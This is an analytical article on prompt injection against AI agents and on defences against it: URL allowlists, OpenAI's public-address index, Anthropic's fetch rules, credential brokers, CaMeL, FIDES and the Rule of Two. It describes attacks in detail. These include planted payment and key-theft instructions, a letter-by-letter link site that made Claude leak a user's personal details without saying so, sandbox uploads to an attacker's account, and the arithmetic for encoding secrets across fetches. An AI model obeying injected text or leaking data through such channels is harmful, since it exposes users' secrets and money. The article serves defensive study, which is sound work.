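| Give a standard refusal | A comment in the page's code |
| Donate through a payment link | The page's metadata |

Sewani calls the people behind all ten "attackers", but several look more like site owners who were joking or protesting. The copyright notice included a request for a poem about corn if the AI system had to say something. The text requesting a refusal was labelled "AI funnies". The request for an API key came with an instruction not to reveal "the flag", a common name for the hidden answer in a hacking contest, so that page may have been part of a puzzle.

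The payment requests are more worrying. The PayPal text gave the amount, the link and the buttons to press, which Sewani takes as a sign that its author meant it to work immediately. That is reasonable, though someone testing whether agents would pay might include the same details. Forcepoint sells protection against such pages, so it has a commercial reason to present them as serious.

Forcepoint verified only that the text was on the pages. Sewani writes that in every case an agent reads the page and "a real-world action executes", but the post reports no agent that obeyed, no stolen key and no payment.

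### From text on a page to an obedient agent

Before the PayPal text could cost anyone $5,000, all of the following would have to happen:

1. An agent opens that page.
2. The agent's fetch tool passes the comment to the model. A tool that extracts only the visible text would drop it.
3. The model treats the comment as an instruction and follows it.
4. The agent has access to a PayPal account with enough money in it.
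5. Neither the agent nor PayPal stops to ask the user, or the user approves.

A copy of the page provides no evidence about any of these steps. The summary test by Khodayari and colleagues covers only the third step, and only partly, because the models had no payment tool. To show that an agent had obeyed, an investigator would need evidence from outside the page, such as a payment record, the agent's own log or a request that reached the attacker's server.

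Text addressed to AI systems can also be there to protect them. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, put a notice at the top of its report on web injections telling AI agents to treat the page as educational and not to follow the commands quoted in it. A search for instructions to AI agents could easily flag that page, even though obeying the notice would make an agent safer.

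The lack of known victims is weak evidence that there are none. In Lan and colleagues' test, 95% of the successful attacks left no trace in the answer, so a real user would have had no reason to report anything. Some website owners may have better evidence. Khodayari and colleagues found 598 injections, on 18 hosts, that worked as traps for AI visitors, for example by telling an agent to contact an outside address. Whoever runs those addresses could count the agents that did so.

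## Which addresses can be fetched automatically?

Even a model that resists most prompt injections will occasionally obey one, so the software that fetches pages needs its own rule about which addresses it may open. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that the alternative, screening incoming text for malicious instructions, usually misses well-developed attacks because detecting them means recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. In its example, an email about a company restructuring asked ChatGPT to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". The attack worked half the time in testing.

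An address is easier to judge than a page of text because ordinary code can look it up in a list, but deciding what belongs on the list is hard.

### Lists of permitted domains

A domain allowlist is easy to write, and the one Lan and colleagues tested stopped every leak. An allowlist suits an agent with a narrow job, such as answering questions from a company's own manuals.

The list approves a whole host, though, including any open redirects on it. Suppose the list includes `news.example`, which has an open redirect at `https://news.example/go?to=`. An injection can get the model to append the attacker's address, with a secret inside it. The check passes because the host is `news.example`, and the redirect then takes the request to the attacker. Checking each redirect against the list would stop this, but not an attack through a permitted host that fetches the attacker's address itself,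 as Microsoft Teams did in EchoLeak.

A permitted host can also store data for an attacker. Oasis Security's *Claude.ai Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration* describes an attack on Claude's chat assistant that needed no outside server. Claude can run code in a sandbox that blocks nearly all network access but, according to TechRadar's *Three high-risk AI vulnerabilities discovered in Claude.ai*, allows connections to `api.anthropic.com`. The attacker's hidden instructions included an API key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude searched the victim's past conversations, wrote what it found to a file and uploaded it to that account. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes the same upload route. The victim's and attacker's accounts use the same host, so a list of permitted hosts can't allow uploads to one and block uploads to the other.

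Wikis, code-sharing sites and web hosts raise a similar problem, because strangers can write pages there. Some, like the Microsoft storage service that got past ChatGPT's image check, also let customers log visits.

Mistakes in matching host names can let in hosts that nobody approved. Claude Code could contact certain trusted sites, such as `docs.python.org`, without asking the user. According to Vulners' *Claude Code has a Domain Validation Bypass*, it checked only whether a host name started with a trusted name, so a look-alike such as `docs.python.org.files.example` would pass.

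Under the rules in Anthropic's *Server tools*, an entry for `example.com` covers all its subdomains, which creates the same risk from rented subdomains as in git-sync. Anthropic's web fetch tool compares only domains, so an entry with a path, such as `example.com/blog`, never matches. That mistake blocks pages the developer wanted if the entry is on a list of permitted sites, but leaves the page open if it is on a list of blocked sites, where the developer may not notice.

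Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* also warns about letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones. A Cyrillic "а" in `amazon.com` makes it a different domain. Software that compares the characters will detect the difference, but a person copying the name into an allowlist may not notice it.

A short list also blocks most of the web. In Anthropic's Claude Science, a proxy on the user's computer lets code that Claude runs connect only to listed domains. But users can add their own domains by default, or an organisation can manage one list for everybody, according to Anthropic's *Network requirements*. This suits work that relies on a few scientific databases. A general assistant has to open sites that nobody anticipated, and OpenAI gives this as a reason for not relying on a list of trusted sites.

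### OpenAI's index of public addresses

OpenAI's rule, published in January 2026, approves individual addresses instead of hosts:

1. A crawler explores the public web and records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. When an agent is about to fetch an address automatically, software checks whether the crawler has recorded that exact address.
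3. If it has, the agent can open the page or load the image.
4. If it hasn't, the software treats the address as unverified. It either tells the agent to try a different website or warns the user, who decides whether to open the link.

Suppose a prompt injection leads ChatGPT to put the login code 305118 into an address on the attacker's site. The crawler may have visited the site, but it won't have found the address containing that code unless someone had already published it. Starting from an open redirect or a server that fetches pages for anyone wouldn't help the attacker, because the first address would still have to contain the code.

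This holds only if the crawler works independently of users. If OpenAI added every address its agents visited to the index, an address containing one person's secret could count as public from then on.

Addresses the user types are an exception. According to Embrace The Red, Rehberger understands this exception to last for the rest of the session.

OpenAI claims only that the rule prevents an agent from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself", which doesn't rule out a leak that the user approves after a warning. OpenAI also says that the rule doesn't make a page trustworthy, stop a site from manipulating the user, or keep harmful instructions out of a page. An attacker can publish such instructions on an ordinary page, wait for the crawler to record the page, and have ChatGPT open it without a warning. If ChatGPT obeys the instructions, it might send an email or change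 a file, and the rule doesn't cover those actions.

In March 2026 OpenAI described the defence more broadly under the name Safe Url. It is meant to detect when the assistant would send a third party information it learned in the conversation. It then either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the assistant to find another way to do the task. OpenAI says most attacks fail before this check is needed because the model refuses to follow their instructions.

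### Anthropic's rule, and a site that worked as a keyboard

Anthropic's web fetch tool, which developers can add to programs built on Claude, doesn't ask whether an address is public. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, the Chinese edition of the current documentation, the tool opens an address only if it has already appeared in one of these places:

- a message from the user
- the result of a tool that the developer's own software runs
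- the result of an earlier web search or web fetch

The tool won't fetch an address that appears only in Claude's own output, so Claude can't add a secret to an address and then open it. It also refuses addresses longer than 250 characters and those that seem to contain a password or key, unless the user or developer supplied that credential.

The developer's own tools can undermine the rule. If Claude writes a command that prints an address containing a secret, and the developer's software runs it and returns the output as a tool result, the web fetch tool will accept the address. An error message that quotes Claude's input would have the same effect. By default, the tool accepts addresses from such results, but developers can exclude these results with the `url_sources` setting.

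When the tool came out in September 2025, Willison wrote in *Claude API* that he had hoped it would accept addresses only from the user's prompts. He was disappointed that it also accepted links from search results and fetched pages.

In *The Memory Heist* (July 2026), the developer Ayush Paul showed how an attacker could use those links against Claude's chat assistant, which keeps a summary of each user and can search their past conversations. He first asked Claude to open an address on his server with his name added to it, and the fetch tool blocked the request.

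Paul then built a site whose front page linked to a separate page for each letter. The page for "a" linked to "aa", "ab", "ac" and so on, and his server created each new page when Claude requested it. Claude could spell any word by following these links, and the rule allowed each one because it appeared on the previous page. The last address contained the whole word, so Paul could read it even if the requests arrived out of order.

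Claude had ignored Paul's simpler injections, so he disguised the site as a coffee shop with a security check that supposedly required AI assistants to identify their users by finding them in an alphabetical directory. Claude gave away Paul's name, employer and home town without showing any sign of this in its chat reply. Willison (2026) notes in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that the site showed the false check only to visitors whose software identified itself as Claude, which made the attack harder to spot. Paul tested the attack on his own account and reports no other victims.

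According to Willison, Anthropic said it had already found the problem, paid Paul no reward, and stopped the fetch tool from following links in pages it had fetched. But the developer documentation still lists earlier fetches as an accepted source of URLs by default, and it dates from at least two months later, since its examples use Claude Opus 5.5. The fix may therefore cover only the chat assistant. Developers can apply the stricter rule by using `url_sources` to accept links from web searches but not from fetched pages, though their agents will be worse at browsing because they can't follow links from one page to the next.

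OpenAI's rule would have stopped Paul's site without this restriction, because no crawler would have recorded pages that didn't exist until Claude asked for them. The rules compare as follows:

| Address | Domain allowlist | OpenAI's rule | Anthropic's developer tool, by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's site, with a secret added by the model | Blocked | Unverified | Blocked, unless a developer's tool repeats it |
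| An open redirect on a permitted site, with a secret added | Allowed, unless the software checks redirects | Unverified | Blocked, unless a developer's tool repeats it |
| A brand-new link on a page the agent has just read | Allowed if the host is listed | Unverified | Allowed |
| A private link that the user pasted | Allowed if the host is listed | Allowed, as Rehberger understands it | Allowed |
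| An old public page that stands for a letter | Allowed if the host is listed | Allowed | Allowed if the address has appeared in the conversation |

The last row describes ZombieAgent's method, but with indexed pages instead of new ones. Rehberger says OpenAI acknowledges in its technical paper that this remains possible.

### How much a choice of address can reveal

Choosing one of N approved addresses conveys up to log₂ N bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. This is the same formula as for ZombieAgent, and with 36 addresses it gives 5.17 bits.

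A random 40-character key made of uppercase and lowercase letters and digits has 62 possibilities for each character, so it contains 40 × log₂ 62, or about 238 bits. Dividing by 5.17 bits per fetch gives 46.07, so the attacker needs at least 47 fetches. If the model could write the address itself, one fetch would be enough.

To encode the key in 47 fetches, the model would have to convert the whole key into a base-36 number. A simpler code using two fetches per character would take 80. Each fetch is another chance for the model to make a mistake or stop following the instructions, and dozens of visits to one unfamiliar blog should stand out in a log.

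Shorter secrets take fewer fetches to steal. A six-digit login code contains about 20 bits, so four fetches are enough. An attacker with a single approved page can learn the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the user's mail mentions a merger, by having the agent open the page only if the answer is yes.

### Would blocking repeats help?

On Embrace The Red, Rehberger suggests keeping a copy of each page for a few minutes and using it if the agent asks again, as an alternative to his proposed ban on repeat visits. He had not tested either idea.

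If the agent can't repeat an address, it has 36 choices for the first fetch, 35 for the next, and so on. It can visit all the pages in 36! different orders, which is enough to encode 138.1 bits. Counting the sequences that stop early raises the total to about 139.5 bits, which is too few to leak the whole 40-character key in one session. The attacker could get about 23 characters, and the remaining 17 would be far too many to guess.

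But a second session would provide another 139.5 bits, enough for the rest of the key. The attacker would need the injection to run again, which could happen if it had been saved in the assistant's memory.

Keeping a stored copy of a page has the same effect as banning repeat visits, because the second visit never reaches the attacker's server. It also lets an honest user return to the page, which a ban would prevent. However, the copy expires after a few minutes, and the attacker can then use the address again. Anthropic's tool already keeps copies by default, though developers can turn this off. The documentation describes this as a way to save time, not as a security measure.

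Neither proposal does much against an attacker with more pages. The table gives the minimum number of fetches:

| Approved addresses | Bits per fetch, with repeats | 40-character key, with repeats | 40-character key, no repeats | Six-digit code, no repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 5.17 | 47 | Impossible in one session | 4 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 36 | 38 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 24 | 24 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 13.29 | 18 | 18 | 2 |

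With 1,000 addresses, the agent hardly ever needs the same one twice, so a ban on repeats wouldn't protect the key. Even 55 addresses, about 50% more than Rehberger's 36, would be enough to send the key without repeating any. Rehberger suggests that an attacker could teach a model a vocabulary of thousands of addresses. The model would need the full list in its context and would have to pick the right entry each time, but it could send the same data by opening far fewer pages.

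Blocking repeats is still worthwhile because it takes few resources and defeats the smallest sets. It would do nothing against Paul's site, where every address was new.

An attacker would learn less if they couldn't see the order of requests. If they have 36 pages and can tell only which ones the agent opened, they can learn at most 36 bits, one per page. Software could hide the order by shuffling requests when an agent asks for several pages at once, but not when the agent has to read one page before choosing the next.

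Limiting the number of fetches reduces how much can leak through any set of addresses. Anthropic's tool has an optional limit, `max_uses`, with no default value. With a limit of ten, fetches from a set of 1,000 addresses could reveal just under 100 bits, or 16 characters of the key. The limit applies to each turn of the conversation, so an injection that still influences the model after the user's next message could trigger ten more fetches.

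Software could also count the bits an agent sends instead of its fetches. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a program that checks messages leaving an agent and tracks how much information goes to each destination, against an allowance that refills over time. This could catch a secret sent in many small pieces, which a filter that checks each request separately would miss.

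To apply the idea to web fetches, the software would have to estimate N, which only the attacker knows. It could assume the worst and count every indexed page on the site, but then an agent reading several articles on a large news site would quickly use up its allowance. The attacker could also spread the pages over several domains.

### Links that no crawler has seen

A crawler with no access to private data will miss many addresses that people have good reason to open, such as a shared document's long private link, a parcel's tracking page, or a news article published ten minutes ago. Under OpenAI's rule, these all count as unverified. Telling the agent to try another website may work for the article, but no other site has the user's document.

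Under Anthropic's rule, the tool can fetch a private link that the user pastes into the chat. By default, it also accepts a link from an email that the developer's software has retrieved, unless the link seems to contain a credential. In that case, the user has to paste the link into a message, which is a reasonable extra step because an attacker who can only send an email can't do it.

However, a "user message" in a developer's program isn't always something the user wrote. A program that summarises emails might put each email's full text into the user message. Any links in the email would then count as the user's own, even if a stranger sent it.

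### What a warning can ask of the user

OpenAI's warning, titled "Check this link is safe", tells the user that the link is unverified and may share data from the conversation with another site. It shows the address and lets the user copy or open it.

It may be hard to tell whether an address is safe from the address alone, because a private link to a shared document can look just like an address containing an encoded password. OpenAI says Safe Url shows the information that would be sent. This is easier to judge, provided the software can recognise the information after the model has encoded it.

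People also learn to ignore warnings they see often. OpenAI makes this argument against strict lists of trusted sites, but it applies equally to its own exact-address rule when someone works with private or very new pages. OpenAI does not report in either of its posts how often the warning appears or how many people click through it. The best argument for the rule is that most pages an assistant needs are probably public and already indexed, so warnings should be rare enough for people to read them.

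An attacker may also target the confirmation step. LayerX claims that repeated approval prompts could weaken some safeguards in Claude's Chrome extension, Shrivastava reports in *Claude's Chrome extension vulnerable to exploitation despite a fix*. LayerX also says it could change buttons and hide warnings on web pages so that a risky action looked safe to Claude. Both attacks required a malicious extension in the user's browser.

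A warning can prevent a leak only if it appears before the request. Claude's Chrome extension has a mode that skips all permission checks, and a setting in the address of its side panel can turn that mode on. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Say Claude for Chrome Flaw Lets Rogue Extensions Trigger Gmail Reads* (2026), a red banner warns the user only after the session has started. Only the extension can currently build that address, so an attacker would need another flaw to use it.

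### Requests that miss the check

OpenAI says Safe Url covers pages and bookmarks that the agent opens in the Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research. Small applications that ChatGPT builds or runs in Canvas and ChatGPT Apps work in a sandbox meant to detect unexpected connections and ask the user's permission.

Rehberger's main practical worry is that some OpenAI developers may not know about the check and will release a feature without it. That had already happened with the iPhone and macOS apps. OpenAI has no control over link previews in Slack or Telegram.

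URL restrictions can be uneven even within one company. Anthropic's chat assistant refused to open an address that Claude had written, but its code sandbox could upload a file to a stranger's account. Claude Code used a separate list of trusted sites, which had its own matching error. Sending all of a product's traffic through one proxy, like the one Claude Science uses for code, makes it harder for a new feature to bypass the restrictions.

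People who handle sensitive material can give up some web access to protect it. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode limits the outbound requests that a prompt injection could use to leak data. Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI is making it available to eligible personal accounts, including free ones, and to small-business accounts that customers set up themselves. Anthropic advises developers to use web fetch only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive, and to consider turning it off if they are worried about leaks.

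## How can secrets and authority be kept away from fetched content?

Rules about addresses limit where a misled agent can send a secret. Another approach is to keep secrets away from the agent, or to give it no power to act on what it has read. This is difficult, partly because secrets often reach the model by accident.

### Why secrets end up near the model

Users can extend many agents with skills, which are small packages of instructions for the model and scripts for it to run. The scripts often run on the user's computer with the agent's permissions, so they can read keys in settings files and environment variables without prompting the user for them.

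Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, measured how often skills leak credentials. In February 2026, they randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, a public marketplace. Keyword searches and code analysis narrowed these to 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate in Claude Code with fake keys, three times on its advertised task and three times with a prompt injection in the content it processed. They then reviewed the 1,427 skills that behaved suspiciously and confirmed leaks in 520, or 3.1% of the sample.

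Of these, 83 were malicious. One offered weather forecasts while its script sent the user's credential file to an attacker. The other 437 leaked through carelessness, in four ways:

| How the credential leaked | Issues | Skills affected |
|---|---|---|
| The script printed it, usually in debugging messages | 1,007 | 352 |
| The developer wrote it into the code, documentation or settings | 249 | 107 |
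| The script passed it in a command or a URL | 110 | 77 |
| It stayed behind in a temporary file, cache or command history | 5 | 5 |

Agent software adds whatever a script prints to the model's context. This makes it risky to print values for debugging, which is usually harmless on a developer's own machine. For example, a skill for Google's office services printed the user's login tokens, so a prompt injection could have made the model leak them.

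Of the careless skills, 237 leaked mainly when the content contained a prompt injection. Chen and colleagues report that 466 skills leaked credentials "during normal execution", but by their classification only 283 leaked consistently without an injection. The larger figure presumably includes skills that leaked when an ordinary task happened to process malicious text.

The 3.1% rate is probably too low for this marketplace because the code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript, didn't follow a secret from one function to another, and could miss a secret copied into a new variable. The rate is based on published skills, not installed ones, so it doesn't measure how many users were exposed.

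The researchers found signs of AI assistance in the development history of 72% of the skills with hardcoded credentials. They suggest that coding assistants spread this practice, but they give no comparable figure for skills without hardcoded credentials. If most skill developers use an assistant, the share might be similar for those skills.

The owner of a leaked key has to cancel it, not just delete it. More than 50 independent copies of the skills still contained credentials that developers had removed from the originals.

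Chen and colleagues recommend that agent software remove recognisable credentials from printed output before the model reads it. This would catch keys with a known format, but it could miss an ordinary-looking password or an encoded key. Withholding the real credential from the script is safer.

### Credential brokers

A credential broker holds the real secret outside the agent's environment and adds it to outgoing requests. Anthropic recommends this arrangement for deployments that need extra security.

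OpenAI offers a broker with its hosted shell, a tool that lets a model run commands in a container on OpenAI's servers. The container has no internet access by default. To allow access, an administrator approves a list of domains for the organisation, and the developer chooses from it for each job. The developer can then attach a "domain secret", which consists of a domain, a name and the secret value.

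Suppose a company's agent looks up customers at `api.crm.example`, which requires a key:

1. The developer allows the container to contact `api.crm.example` and registers the key for that domain under the name `CRM_KEY`.
2. The model writes a command that requests a customer's record, with `$CRM_KEY` in place of the key.
3. The container runs the command and sends the request with a placeholder in its Authorization header.
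4. A separate program, which OpenAI calls a sidecar, checks the destination and replaces the placeholder with the real key.
5. The service returns the record, which goes into the model's context.

If the record contains an injected instruction to send the key to `files.example`, the request fails because the container can't connect to that host. Even if the developer had allowed the host, the attacker would receive only the placeholder. A debugging message would also print only the placeholder, which prevents the most common leak in the skills study.

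The broker doesn't stop harmful use of the key at the approved host. The injection could lead the model to write a request to `api.crm.example` that deletes the customer's record or downloads everybody else's, and the sidecar would add the key as usual. The attacker never obtains the key but can still misuse it through the agent, which makes the agent a confused deputy.

The approved host might also return the key in its reply. OpenAI's example sends a test key to `httpbin.org`, a site that repeats the headers it receives, and asks the model to describe the reply. OpenAI says raw secrets do not appear in the model's context, but doesn't describe any step that removes them from replies. Without such a step, the site's reply would reveal the key to the model. A more cautious version of the example requests only a status code and tells the model not to print headers.

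A broker protects only the secrets it holds. Deno's code sandboxes tie each secret to named hosts but can contact any host by default. An injection couldn't steal those secrets from the sandbox, but it could send out other data, such as a customer list, unless the developer had also restricted the network. OpenAI advises developers to allow only domains that attackers can't use to receive stolen data.

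That advice would not have helped in the attack on Claude's code sandbox, where the attacker supplied a key to their own account on a permitted host. A broker could block this kind of upload by rejecting any credential it had not added itself, but it would have to recognise every header and address format in which the service accepts a key.

Some software doesn't work well with placeholders. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a separate option for agents that check a key's format before using it, and for services that expect the key in the body of a request. For agents that support it, Docker lets the user sign in outside the sandbox, so the login token never enters the sandbox. OpenClaw has a proxy that gives commands placeholders, but users have to turn it on. By default, OpenClaw withholds stored secrets from those commands altogether, which is safe but may lead users to paste keys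 in by hand.

### Tokens with narrow powers and short lives

Limiting misuse at an approved host requires restricting what the credential can do there. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how Claude Code on the web does this for git, which developers use to record code changes and exchange them with services such as GitHub.

Claude works in a sandbox that contains a limited credential for Anthropic's proxy, not the user's GitHub token. When Claude sends changes, the proxy verifies the credential and inspects the request, checking, for example, that the changes are going to the branch (a separate line of development) chosen for the task. The proxy attaches the GitHub token only after these checks pass. If an injection tells Claude to overwrite the project's main branch, the proxy rejects the request, even if the GitHub token would have allowed it.

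Claude could still put harmful code on the permitted branch, so somebody has to review the changes before merging them. But code review is a normal step in software development, and a reviewer can inspect the whole change at once instead of approving each command.

The same principle applies to money. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker whom some customers will try to deceive, so the employer uses software to cap the refunds the worker can give. A payment tool with a $50 limit would have blocked the $5,000 PayPal payment requested on one of Forcepoint's web pages, even if the agent had tried to make it.

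A short token lifetime helps mainly after a theft. If a token expires after 15 minutes, an attacker who finds it in a server log the next day can't use it. A short lifetime does little against an injection that makes the agent misuse the token immediately. It also doesn't help if the attacker gets a refresh token, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens when the old ones expire. The Google skill in the study by Chen and colleagues printed both access and refresh tokens. A broker should therefore keep the refresh token and give the agent's environment, at most, a short-lived access token.

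Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code also restricts which files and hosts Claude can reach. Anthropic considers both limits necessary because an agent with open network access could send out any key it found, and one with access to all files could change the system to escape the network limit. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%. Fewer prompts should leave users less tired of reading them, but Anthropic doesn't report whether users judged the remaining ones more carefully.

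### CaMeL: a plan made before reading

Brokers and narrow tokens limit the damage after an injection has misled the model. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps fetched text away from the model that decides what to do. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to split an agent's work between two models.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and send the summary to Julie:

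1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short Python program that fetches the page, gets a summary and sends it to Julie.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the page's text in a variable. The planning model never sees the text.
3. To get the summary, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from and checks the operator's policies before each tool call.

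An injection on the page could make the quarantined model write a false summary, but it couldn't add a step that emails the summary to someone else, because the program was complete before anything read the page.

The fixed plan protects less when a step takes its details from fetched text. If the user asks the agent to send the summary to the contact address on the page, the page's author chooses who receives it. If the quarantined model writes a web address after reading private notes and a stranger's page, an injection in the page could make it put text from the notes in the address. The operator needs policies for these cases, such as one that blocks web requests containing private data.

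The program can also contain a choice, such as replying to an email only if it is urgent. A stranger can then influence which branch runs by writing an urgent-sounding email, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls branch steering. The stranger can choose between the actions in the plan but can't add new ones.

Peters-Gill and colleagues studied what happens when several CaMeL agents work together. In one test, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, summarised it, and told a notification agent to send the summary to Julie on Slack. The database contained an injection. The first two agents treated the data as untrusted, but the coordinator pasted the summary into its message to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole message as a request from its user and emailed the applicants' details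 to the attacker.

Multi-CaMeL fixes this by giving the agents two channels. An agent sends another agent instructions in a message and passes any fetched data as separate variables. The interpreter rejects a message that contains anything derived from a tool's output.

They tested both versions on a multi-agent form of AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark that simulates office work, banking, Slack and travel booking. Each model faced 949 tasks with injections:

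| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

Flash Lite's low rate without CaMeL probably doesn't show good judgment, because the model completed only 28% of ordinary tasks and may have been unable to carry out many of the attackers' tasks either. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so CaMeL had no measurable benefit for that model in this test. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the benchmark's attacks don't adapt to their target, and that stronger attacks have succeeded against every frontier model in large-scale testing.

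CaMeL also prevented agents from completing some legitimate tasks. On a second benchmark, of 112 multi-step professional tasks, it reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. One reason for these losses is that the planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output without seeing it. The researchers had to add descriptions of every tool's output format to get reasonable results.

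*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all attacks in the original AgentDojo with "comparable task performance". Newer results from Peters-Gill and colleagues are less favourable, and their experiments tested only the fixed plan, with all policies turned off. Adding policies that block private data from leaving would probably stop some additional legitimate tasks.

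### FIDES: labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a different approach from Microsoft researchers. The model still plans one step at a time, but software attaches two labels to every piece of data, one for who may read it and one for whether it came from a trusted source.

When the agent combines data, it also combines the labels. Suppose Ana and Ben may read a salary file, and Ben and Carl may read some project notes. Only Ben may read a summary of both, because only he may read both sources. If either source is untrusted, the summary is untrusted too.

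Before each tool call, FIDES can apply two rules:

- **Confidentiality:** everyone who will receive the data must be allowed to read it. If R is the set of recipients and S is the set of permitted readers, R must be a subset of S.
- **Integrity:** the agent may take a consequential action, such as sending money, only if untrusted data did not influence the decision.

Requesting a page from a stranger's website sends the stranger the address requested. The confidentiality rule therefore blocks an address containing the salary summary, even if the model has encoded the summary, because the label doesn't depend on what the text looks like.

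With these rules alone, an agent would lose most of its powers as soon as it read a web page, because everything it decided afterwards would count as untrusted. FIDES delays this by storing untrusted results in variables and showing the model only the variables' names. The model can pass a variable to another tool without reading its contents, or have a quarantined model extract something from it.

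The model sometimes needs to know what is in a variable before it can choose the next step. For example, a user may ask the agent to check the latest emails and create a calendar event if anybody has requested a meeting:

1. FIDES stores the emails in a variable.
2. The quarantined model answers whether they contain a meeting request. Software allows only "yes" or "no".
3. The planning model reads the answer.
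4. If the answer is "yes", the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The planning model passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

A stranger could cause a false "yes" and an unwanted event. But a one-bit answer can't carry instructions to do something else, so the operator can choose to accept it despite its untrusted source.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent carried out 152 injected tasks. With policy checks on, neither FIDES nor the ordinary agent carried out any, after the researchers excluded cases that they judged AgentDojo had counted wrongly. The checks therefore provided the security, while FIDES's variables helped the agent complete more legitimate tasks under them:

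| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the ordinary agent with checks. However, it completed about 50% of tasks on average across the four settings, compared with about 84% for the unprotected agent. FIDES did better with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, which raised its completion rate on travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Both models are now old, and the CaMeL results suggest that task completion would fall less with newer ones.

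The result of zero successful attacks also depended on accurate labels. AgentDojo doesn't include labels, so the researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. The labels therefore covered every place where an injection could appear. A company labelling its own data wouldn't know where attackers will put their text, and FIDES can't protect against an injection in a field marked as trusted.

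FIDES controls the data inside tool calls, but an observer may still learn something from which calls the agent makes. Costa and colleagues accept this small leak because preventing it would rule out too many useful actions.

### Fewer powers in one session

Operators can also limit an agent without tracking its data. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in 2025, allows an agent at most two of three properties in one session:

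- It processes untrusted content.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, a person should supervise the agent. The rule resembles Willison's "lethal trifecta", but the rule's third property covers actions such as deleting files as well as sending data out.

Under this rule, an agent that summarises strangers' emails could read the mailbox but not send messages, fetch links or display images from the web. A research agent could browse freely if it had no access to the user's accounts. An agent that moves money could use private records only if strangers couldn't add to or change them.

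Operators can apply the rule without new software, but they have to find every way an agent can communicate. Link previews, for example, can give a chatbot the third property even if it has no web tool. Memory is another problem because it connects sessions, as in ZombieAgent. If an agent saves a memory after reading untrusted content, any later session that loads that memory should also count as processing untrusted content.

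The rule also permits some harmful combinations. An agent without private data can still post spam if it reads a stranger's instructions and can write to public websites.

A browser agent that works in the user's logged-in sessions can easily have all three properties. One way to restrict it is to keep two lists for each task, one of the sites it may read and a shorter one of the sites where it may also click and type. To summarize a travel page, the agent would only need to read the travel site. It then couldn't post on Twitter or open Facebook's login form, as Do Browser did in tests by Shapira and colleagues.

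In LayerX's puzzle attack, the reading list would have contained the puzzle site but not GitHub, so the browser would have stopped at the redirect. This is reliable only if the browser checks the site after every redirect and before showing the page to the model.

If the model can add sites to the lists after reading a page, an injection in that page may persuade it to add a site the attacker chose. If software derives the lists from the user's request alone, it will miss sites that nobody could have predicted, and the user will have to answer more questions. The limits also can't separate public and private material on the same site. An agent working on GitHub, for example, may need to read both private code and public bug reports, which strangers can write.

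### When the task is to act on fetched text

The main objection to all these designs is that people often want an agent to act on what it reads. A user may ask it to pay the bill in an attached file, follow an installation guide or complete the tasks in a shared document. The planner can't choose the right steps until something has read the text, which may come from a stranger.

Costa and colleagues classify 20 of the 97 tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark as ones where the right sequence of actions depends on fetched data. These make up 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks. The proportion in real use could be higher or lower, because the benchmark's designers chose the tasks.

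Costa and colleagues reply that many of FIDES's failures were intentional. Several banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and the policy blocked the resulting payments. Blocking them was correct for security, since a forged bill would have looked the same. But a user with a genuine bill would still have to pay it themselves.

They also offer ways to recover some of these tasks. Limiting an answer to a few choices works when the agent only has to select from actions the user would expect, as with the meeting request. A policy can allow untrusted text in the body of a message but require the recipient to come from a trusted source. With better labels, an agent could, for example, accept a password-reset link only from a sender the user trusts. This is still risky if an attacker takes over the sender's account or a colleague forwards a stranger's text.

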